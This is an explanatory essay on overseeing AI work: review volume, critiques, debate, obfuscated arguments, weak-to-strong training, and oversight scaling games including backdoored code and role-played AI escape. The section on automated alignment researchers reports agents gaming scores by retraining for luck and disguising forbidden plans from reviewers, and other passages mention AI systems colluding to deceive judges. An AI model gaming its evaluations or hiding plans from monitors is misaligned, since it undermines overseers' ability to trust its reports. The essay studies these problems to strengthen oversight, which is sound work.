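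The company reached its target after ten months. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Human reviewers also wrote comments on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers checked less closely, because it is hard to see why twice as many changes would need no comment. A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody looked, though, since a reviewer may read a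 change carefully and have nothing to say.

Despite this, the usual measures of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

The merge rate is very weak evidence of the quality of review, because it would be high if reviewers simply approved everything. Reversals are more informative, since many obvious defects would have forced the company to undo more changes. He and colleagues therefore take the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But people only undo a change if they notice a problem and decide that reversal is the best fix. The reversal rate doesn't include a security hole that nobody has found, or code that will be difficult to modify in three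 years. The flat rates would also fit a company whose automated reviewers caught defects well, or one whose human reviewers had never caught many.

Human review at the company seems to have dropped more because of the volume of code than because reviewers trusted AI too much. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, the AI-written ones were as likely as the others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments after June 2025 and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

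Evidence from public code is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests made by a person together with AI closed without explicit review. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests merged faster than people's on average, but those from four of the five agents attracted more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations with AI projects, finds that people reviewed pull requests with traces of AI less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor, so a few highly active contributors may account for it.

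Research papers could pile up in the same way. Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, describe an automated research system that wrote over 166 papers in about 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. A scientist who spent 40 hours a week reviewing papers, at four hours each, would finish about 25 in that time. Pal and Mueller's software helps people choose which papers to read, partly based on an automated reviewer's scores. They say the software doesn't check the papers' scientific claims.

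### Time, skill or novelty?

An overseer can miss an error because she has too little time, because she isn't skilled enough, or because the solution is so unfamiliar that her experience doesn't help. More reviewers would help if time is short, and better experts would help if skill is lacking, but these might not be enough if nobody has seen anything like the solution before.

The software company's problem was mostly time, which also mattered in Wen's reading task. The passages averaged perhaps 3,700 words (about 5,000 tokens), which take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, but the evaluators had only three minutes. The researchers knew which answers were right because other people had answered the same questions without a time limit. Wen and colleagues didn't compare more and less skilled evaluators, so we can't tell from their study how much an expert would have helped.

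Skill is a better explanation for the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 55% of the time. If the drop in the Polish study was real, it probably reflects lost skill or attention, because the doctors had found more adenomas without AI a few months earlier.

These experiments provide little evidence about how well people check novel work. The reading questions had answers people had already agreed on, the programming problems came with reference solutions, and doctors have long known what an adenoma looks like. People may have been unable to produce some of the answers in the time they had, but someone had already conceived of answers of that kind.

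Novelty might make people either too suspicious of work or too impressed by it. Some Go players were ready to dismiss AlphaGo's move 37 as an operator's mistake because it looked strange, whereas the experts in Chenglei Si's experiment overrated a language model's research ideas. Neither case shows the effect of novelty alone, because the players and the experts also had to predict how the move or the idea would turn out.

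When people miss faults in a strange solution, it is hard to tell whether the cause is unfamiliarity or complexity, because strange solutions are often complicated too. A fairer test would give the same engineers conventional and machine-made amplifier designs of similar complexity, plant faults in some of each, and allow plenty of time to find them. If the engineers still missed more faults in the machine-made designs, unfamiliarity would be the most likely reason.

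## Can AI systems help people check other AI systems?

An overseer who lacks the time or skill to check a solution could ask another AI system for help. Methods that let a weaker overseer judge a stronger system, usually with such help, are called scalable oversight. The help is useful only if the overseer can tell when the helper is wrong, so most of these methods try to break a judgement that is too hard for a person into smaller ones that a person can make.

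### Critiques

The simplest method is to have a model list the faults in an answer, since people can often confirm a bug they would never have found themselves.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The models also reported problems that didn't exist. Larger models were better critics, but the flaws in their own answers were harder to find, so it isn't obvious that critiques will keep up as models improve.

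Invented faults matter most when the system is already accurate. The overseer in the earlier example corrects half of a system's mistakes and wrongly reverses 2% of its right answers. With a critic, she might correct 80% of the mistakes but wrongly reverse 10% of the right answers. The critic would then raise the accuracy of her final decisions from 85% to 87% if the system is right 73% of the time, but lower it from 97.5% to about 90% if the system is right 99% of the time.

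### Breaking a question into parts

Some questions are hard mainly because they take many steps to answer. Amplification, an approach that Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, recursively breaks such questions into smaller ones.

1. A person receives a question she can't answer directly and splits it into smaller questions.
2. An AI model answers the smaller questions, and she combines its answers.
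3. Developers train the model to give the combined answer by itself.
4. She uses the improved model for her next set of smaller questions, which can now be harder.

Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, compared this to building a tree on the podcast AXRP (2021). The model first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks, then a person who gives small tasks to that model, and so on. If every question splits into five, four levels produce 625 small questions.

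Errors can build up in a tree of that size. If each of the 625 answers has a 99.9% chance of being right, and a single mistake ruins the result, the final answer is right only about 54% of the time. Someone also has to think of the right smaller questions, which is difficult when a solution depends on an idea that nobody has had.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having a second AI system decide what to question.

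1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, receive the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most useful true information.
4. One side's win is the other's loss, and training makes the winner's behaviour more likely.

For example, a traveller asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller hadn't thought of either point, but she can check both.

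The method relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, each side does best by being honest, because the other will expose any lie. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

A debate can be short because it follows one line of argument instead of covering every point. Similarly, a novice who can't judge a strange Go move by looking at it can watch two copies of a strong program play on from that position and see which one wins.

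Counting prime numbers shows how debate narrows a dispute. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge can add, but has time to test only one number to see if it is prime.

1. Bob disputes the total, so Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. She says 15 up to 50 and 11 above.
2. Bob knows that 15 is correct, so he challenges the upper half.
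3. Alice splits her 11 into 7 from 51 to 75 and 4 from 76 to 100. Bob challenges the 7.
4. After four more splits, Alice is claiming that 57 is prime.
5. The judge divides 57 by 3, gets 19, and declares Bob the winner.

Alice's two numbers must add up to the total she has already claimed, so at least one of them is always wrong. If she had said 25 at the start, she could have given the true count every time, and Bob would have had no lie to expose.

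The same procedure works on a long calculation. Alice states the result at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this until a single step is left for the judge to check. A calculation of about a million steps needs 20 halvings, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. Reading every step, at ten seconds each, would take the judge four months without a break.

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe how far this could go. In an NP problem, the judge checks a single certificate. In a debate, Alice's answer is right if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge agrees with her. In symbols this is ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …), where q is the question, the x's are the statements, and H is the judge's quick check at the end. (∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".)

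With one statement, this formula describes NP. If the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's size, it describes PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE includes all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, much harder problems, such as perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

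So in theory, a judge with little time could get correct answers to questions far beyond NP. But the theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and the judge checks without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, and they worry that real judges will favour what they already believe. They also point out that a debate follows one line of evidence, while many judgements require weighing several.

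### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob can lead the judge to an error only if he knows where it is. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people in which honest debaters often could not do this. A dishonest debater could construct what the paper called an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

Prime numbers again provide an example. Let x be the product of two enormous primes, and suppose Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor of x. Both debaters know from a fast test that x isn't prime, so Bob knows that at least one of her claims is false. But he can't tell which one without finding a factor, which is practically impossible. If he guesses, the debate will almost certainly end at a number that doesn't divide x, and Alice will win.

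If the judge ruled for Bob whenever he insisted that there was a flaw somewhere, a dishonest Bob could defeat every true argument. In this example the judge could run the fast test herself, but there may be no such test for a reactor design whose safety case rests on 10,000 calculations.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument in that form can be far too long to produce, even if a version that only an AI system could judge is short.

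A newer proposal, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), has Bob estimate probabilities instead of having to find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the smaller claims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
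4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.
5. Alice gains points when she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points when she is wrong.

Suppose Alice's argument needs ten claims to be true, but exactly one is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, and adds that one must be false, so the conclusion fails. If Alice picks a claim and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time. She gains nothing on average, so hiding the flaw no longer helps her.

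Alice is sure to win with a true argument only if she can answer every smaller claim it uses and the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about the whole. More precisely, if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is a fixed number.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs ten claims all to be true, ρ is 10. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim. With five splits, that is about 1 in 4,000 for the drug and 1 in a million for the ten claims. Rewards that small might be hard to learn from.

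If either assumption fails, the protocol can reject a true argument, but a false one still loses on average. This is safer than accepting false arguments, but it doesn't help an overseer who needs to know whether a delicate argument is correct. Bob's computation can also grow very quickly with the number of smaller claims per round. The theorem's bound contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q claims, which is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten.

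Even this theorem was hard to check. An earlier version defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the error.

### Do debates help real judges?

Irving and colleagues ran a small test in which the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

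In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76% and of human judges from 60% to 88%. Much of the benefit may have come from the debaters quoting the hidden story, since Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that year that when the debaters had no extra information, judges who heard a debate weren't consistently more accurate than judges who answered alone. An overseer looking at a strange chip layout is more like Kenton's judges, because she can see the whole design but can't tell whether it is good.

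Elasky and colleagues studied this harder case with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argued for its answer without a critic. The judge's score, macro-F1, averages how well it identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If half the answers are right, a judge that approves everything scores 33 out of 100.

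| Proposer and critic | Judge | Change from consultancy to debate, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two differences are not statistically significant. In the three successful pairs, the improvement came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong answers. The critic was also clearly better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when it had a critique to read. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so at least on these tasks, a single critique would have worked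 nearly as well as a debate.

People may benefit more from debates between AI models than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar technologies, such as organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half of the participants started with a mistaken belief. After reading a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they chose the correct one of two statements 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. A single model arguing for one side didn't help.

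That is a real improvement, but 57.6% is not far above a coin flip. When the researchers combined several people's judgements in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. They also describe the benefit as carrying over to related questions, but that difference was far from statistically significant (p = 1.0). Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance.

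A debater can also win by style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, faulty logic or heavy emphasis on early information. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was accusing the right person.

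The experiment probably overstates the problem, because the opponent's speeches stayed the same and so couldn't point out the tricks. The researchers also kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge. But training a system to win debates would also select for tricks that work. Carro and colleagues cite recent work in which debate training improved accuracy in mathematics while the debaters learned to exploit the judge. They also cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues in which debate training led to less specification gaming than a standard method that relies on AI feedback.

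Weak judges may do better when two models cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight (2026)* tested a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge's results were 6.3% better on average than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% worse.

### Training a strong model on a weak overseer's labels

A different approach is to train the stronger system on the overseer's judgments, even though some will be wrong, and hope it learns what she meant. In weak-to-strong training, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, a weak model stands in for the human overseer. It labels examples, some of them wrongly, and researchers train a stronger model on those labels. The strong model may already understand the task well from earlier training, in which case the labels only have to show it which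 task to do.

Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 90% if it trained on correct labels. If it reaches 80% after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered two-thirds of the gap.

The strong model may learn to reproduce the overseer's mistakes. Random mistakes do less harm, because no simple rule predicts them. But if an overseer always approves confident answers, a strong model can easily learn to sound confident. The method also doesn't show whether a particular answer is right, so it can supplement checking but not replace it.

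In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced that AI agents had worked to improve this kind of training. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the gap in five days, while human researchers had recovered 23% in seven. Those figures are second-hand. The researchers could also score each attempt against known answers, which an overseer of work beyond human ability wouldn't have.

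### What happens as the gap grows?

An overseer that can check today's systems may not be able to check much stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how quickly oversight gets worse. They had language models of different strengths play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat the oversight.

They rated the models' general ability with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, from a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. A gap of 400 points means voters should prefer the stronger model about ten times out of eleven. The researchers fitted lines to the results and estimated how often the overseer would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger.

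| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Choose the right one of two answers | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out with others which player is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who picked at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better on one set of debate questions, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. The trend was worse for hidden code, where attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did. Stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding a working one.

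One way to handle a large capability gap is to have a trusted model check a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so five steps that each work 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculate that extra steps can help a great deal when the game favours the overseer, but that a single step is best when it favours the opponent. Their estimates already assume the best number of steps.

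The percentages do not predict how often real oversight will fail. The opponents were following instructions to deceive, the hidden code was often obvious to people, and a role-played escape is much easier than a real one. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but a fault that one model misses could easily carry over to the next.

### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems can also do some of the research into making other AI systems safe. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to fix ten known problems in smaller models, such as deception or agreeing with a user's false beliefs.

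People chose the problems and the tests, and the agents did most of the research. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained the model for about 30 minutes, and used the score to decide what to try next.

For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score). The researchers combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. A method that achieved 81% of the possible improvement on one test and 1% on another would get 9%, not 41%. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and tried the best ones on a test the agents had never seen. For all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on that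 hidden test.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers also spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure also partly reflects luck, because it was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't regard the 85% and 20% figures as a direct comparison either.

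Before seeing any results, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method so that people could follow the work. A second model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed. Most methods were variations on published techniques, so a specialist could probably follow them. For example, 98% of the methods for reducing agreement with false beliefs built on the same earlier paper. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the methods as increasingly complex during each run, but its ratings don't measure how well people understand them.

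The number of papers is a bigger obstacle. The agents produced 1,601 methods, and one person spending half an hour on each method's paper would need 20 working weeks to read them all. In practice, people would read only the papers on the winning methods and rely on AI monitors for the rest.

Those monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. Most of the agents involved had trained the same model again in the hope of a luckier score, but some had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one flagged attempt reached the top three for its problem. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors detected, and they ran on the same model as the agents.

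Another test gives a small example of a weaker system helping to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a behavioural safety test, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

These agents are search programs that use the safety tests as their evaluator. Their results show that AI can find good fixes for problems people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. If nobody has written a test for a dangerous behaviour, the agents would also have no score to improve.

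### Who checks the checker?

People who need a second AI system to judge the first one's work may not be able to judge the second one's work either. Irving and colleagues recognise this problem. An answer can have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, and both the criticism that points it out and the reply to that criticism can be wrong.

They reply that the chain can end at something a person can judge alone. They imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice must name the first mistake, and the debaters narrow the dispute to one small inference. The judge may be able to see that it follows from statements both sides accept, even if she doesn't know what all the words mean. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* sets the stricter goal that every answer people rely on should ultimately rest on something a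 human fully understood.

Debate works if the debaters can find the disputed step and the judge can assess it. In an obfuscated argument, the debaters can't find that step. If parents are judging a debate about which school will make their child happier at forty, they can't assess the disputed step, because narrowing the dispute never produces a fact they can check today.

Another reply is that the critic doesn't have to be trustworthy. A bug report is useful even from a dishonest critic, as long as the overseer can confirm the bug. But when a critic reports no bugs, that is reassuring only if it looked properly and had a reason to report what it found. Debate is meant to provide that reason by making one side's loss the other's gain. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

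Two systems can also miss the same fault without cooperating, especially if they are copies of one model or have parts in common, like Lean and the proof checker that shared its bug. Using models from different developers would help, though the models may still have learned from much of the same text.

An overseer can test a checker before relying on it by giving it work with known faults and counting how many it finds. Elasky and colleagues recommend this kind of check to see whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. People have already found or planted the faults in such a test, so a good score is weaker evidence that the checker would catch a design failure nobody has imagined.

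## Is it enough that a design works if nobody can explain it?

An overseer who has no proof, and no AI checker she fully trusts, can still test a solution, as engineers do with the pixelated radio chips they can't explain. People already accept many useful things on that basis.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they judged the drug by what happened to the patients who took it.

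Medical explanations have often been less reliable than this kind of evidence. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers who gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer stopped the trial early because those people were getting cancer and dying at higher rates than the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although most presumably had a plausible theory behind them.

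Defenders of opaque medical AI argue that a hospital should prefer the more accurate system even if nobody can explain its diagnoses, because a less accurate one misses more diseases. Critics reply that a diagnosis helps only if the doctor interprets it correctly and the patient accepts it, so a slightly less accurate system that doctors understand could do more good. A trial could settle this for a particular pair of systems if it compared patients' health and not just diagnostic accuracy.

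A neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die is a harder case for the defenders. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that it rated patients with asthma as safer than average. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. But a doctor who relied on the prediction to send them home would have put them in danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that people could read and correct.

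The defenders answer that the network had learned to predict who dies under standard care, and it did that correctly. In their view, the mistake would be to use it for a different decision without first testing it on that decision. That seems correct, but somebody has to notice that the decision is different. A readable model makes this much easier, because a doctor who sees that asthma lowers the predicted risk will probably ask why.

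### Can a reliable record replace an explanation?

Philosophers encountered the same problem with computer simulations. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) call a process opaque to a person if she can't access and check every step that is supposed to justify its result. A large simulation is opaque to everyone because it has too many steps for anyone to check.

Durán and Formanek argue that people can still be justified in believing a simulation's result if the process is reliable, meaning that it produces trustworthy results most of the time. They adapt a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used an espresso machine as an example. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas one good cup from an unreliable machine was luck. They call their version "computational reliabilism" and list four sources of evidence that a simulation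 is reliable.

1. **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve. Validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
2. **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see which results they share. For example, two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when infections would peak, but one infected 5 to 10% more of the population because it left out details of who meets whom. This gives more support to the predicted timing than to the predicted size.
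3. **A history of successes and failures** with the same methods.
4. **Expert knowledge**, which is rather weak evidence by itself.

Each source also has to be reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of justification ends.

Their account fits simulations better than it fits machine-made designs. People write the equations for a simulation, so there is something to verify. A pattern of pixels on a chip doesn't implement any equations an engineer wrote. If the design is new, it also has no track record, and experts' experience may count against it. The overseer is left mostly with validation and robustness, which in practice means measuring the design under many conditions.

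Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, is stricter about what good test results can justify. He distinguishes between using an opaque neural network to find an idea and treating its output as the finding. The opacity does no harm in the first case, because scientists then justify the idea by other means.

One of his examples is about knots. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was related to an algebraic property called its signature, but they didn't know how. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Three of the measurements accounted for most of its success. The mathematicians used these to write a conjecture, found counterexamples, revised it and proved the revised version in a proof that doesn't mention the network.

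The other example is predicting where aftershocks will occur. Given one place that had an aftershock and one that didn't, the best existing theory ranked the first higher about 58% of the time, and a neural network did so 85% of the time. Researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three quantities that explained nearly all the variation in them. They could then improve the theory and defend it in the usual way.

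Duede argues that accuracy on test data is not enough when people treat a neural network's output as knowledge in its own right or base a high-stakes decision on it. Durán and Formanek would allow both uses if there were enough evidence of reliability.

With a radio chip, an overseer can follow only part of Duede's advice. She doesn't need to explain the search that found the layout, since she can measure the finished chip independently. But the layout itself goes into the phone, and no theory later replaces it. Her measurements also don't show how the chip will behave in untested conditions.

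### A circuit that told two tones apart

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that worked perfectly in the conditions where it evolved and less well outside them. Thompson used a chip made of small logic cells that software can rewire, and let an evolutionary algorithm, like the one behind NASA's antenna, configure the cells in a 10 by 10 corner. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

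This is easy with a clock to time the tones, but the circuit had no clock. A signal passes through a cell in a few billionths of a second, while even the faster tone repeats every ten-thousandth of a second. Many people thought the task was impossible with 100 cells.

The search began with 50 random configurations. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it five bursts of each tone, and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones. After about 4,100 generations, the output switched between the two voltages with no errors visible on an oscilloscope. The experiment took two to three weeks.

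To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson held cells at a constant value and checked whether the behaviour changed. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of those 32 had no path of connections to the output, yet performance became much worse when he held one of them constant. He suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. The search could use such effects because it scored circuits on a physical chip rather than in a simulator.

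The circuit also depended on temperature. While the circuit evolved, the chip stayed within about 5°C of 31°C. Thompson later heated the chip to 43°C and cooled it to 23.5°C. At both temperatures, the output for one of the tones occasionally flickered to the wrong voltage. When he moved the best circuit to a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. He worried that it would not work on another chip of the same type, because no two are exactly alike, but he didn't try one in this experiment.

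These failures were mild, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance in the new corner. But the original tests could not have revealed the failures, however many were run, because every test used the same corner of the same chip at nearly the same temperature.

Thompson could find the problem without fully explaining the circuit because he knew that delays in silicon vary with temperature. An engineer with that kind of general knowledge knows which conditions to vary. Conventional designers also restrict how the parts of a circuit can interact, partly so that small physical differences don't matter. Thompson wanted to keep the freedom of his method, so he proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He acknowledged that this couldn't cover every combination.

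### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose each use of a design has an independent probability p of failure. The chance of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If no failures occur, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

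| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

Showing that a design's failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A design with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all of them. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same claim.

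Thompson's evaluations took five seconds each. At that speed, three million trials would take about 174 days. A hospital that tried a treatment on 3,000 patients a year would need a thousand years to reach the same number.

The trials also have to reflect the conditions of use. Suppose a circuit always fails below 10°C, and one in every 1,000 uses is that cold. If the manufacturer runs three million trials in a warm laboratory, all of them succeed, and the calculation gives an upper bound on the failure rate of one in a million. The real rate is 1,000 times higher. If the manufacturer ran the trials at temperatures sampled from actual use, it would have a 95% chance of seeing a failure within the first 3,000.

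Another mistake is to count the tests used to select a design as evidence that it works. Suppose a search produces 10,000 designs that each fail 5% of the time, and tests each one 100 times. About 59 of them will pass every test by luck, since 0.95^100 is about 0.6%. Someone who saw only one of those 59 would calculate an upper bound of 3% on its failure rate, which is below the true rate of 5%. The overseer needs new trials, run after the design is selected.

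Engineers can approve a bridge without three million trials because they have a well-tested theory of how loads act on structures. The theory lets them use evidence from other bridges, and from tests of steel and concrete, to predict how a new one will behave. An explanation can therefore replace a lot of testing, but only if the theory behind it is good. The surgeons who removed too much tissue also had an explanation, but it was based on a poor theory.

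### Superhuman Go programs with a simple weakness

The Go program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. By the same calculation, its chance of losing such a game was probably below 14%. KataGo, a later program, is stronger. But these results came from games against opponents who were trying to play good Go.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although it loses to amateurs. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger people can easily learn to avoid. Human experts have used the same strategy to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

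KataGo's developer added positions of this kind to its training, and it learned to defend against the original attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers that beat the improved versions. They also alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final defender, won 81% of its games against it. Using a different type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either.

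*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that another change to the network cut the original attack's success rate from about 70% to 24%. That result is only weak evidence of how the new network would do against an attacker trained against it, which is the kind of test the earlier repairs had failed. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still listed KataGo's vulnerability among the known imperfections of Go programs.

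The 3/n rule doesn't apply when an opponent chooses the inputs. A position that ordinary players reach once in a million games can come up in every game against someone who knows the weakness. An overseer who expects opponents should also pay people, or train programs, to look for failures. If they find none, she can't calculate a failure rate from that, but she knows roughly how much effort an attacker could make without succeeding.

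### When testing is enough

Testing works best for something that people will use many times in much the same way. A manufacturer can test thousands of copies of a radio amplifier under conditions similar to those in a phone. The plan to cool the planet with particles can't be tested this way, because there is only one atmosphere.

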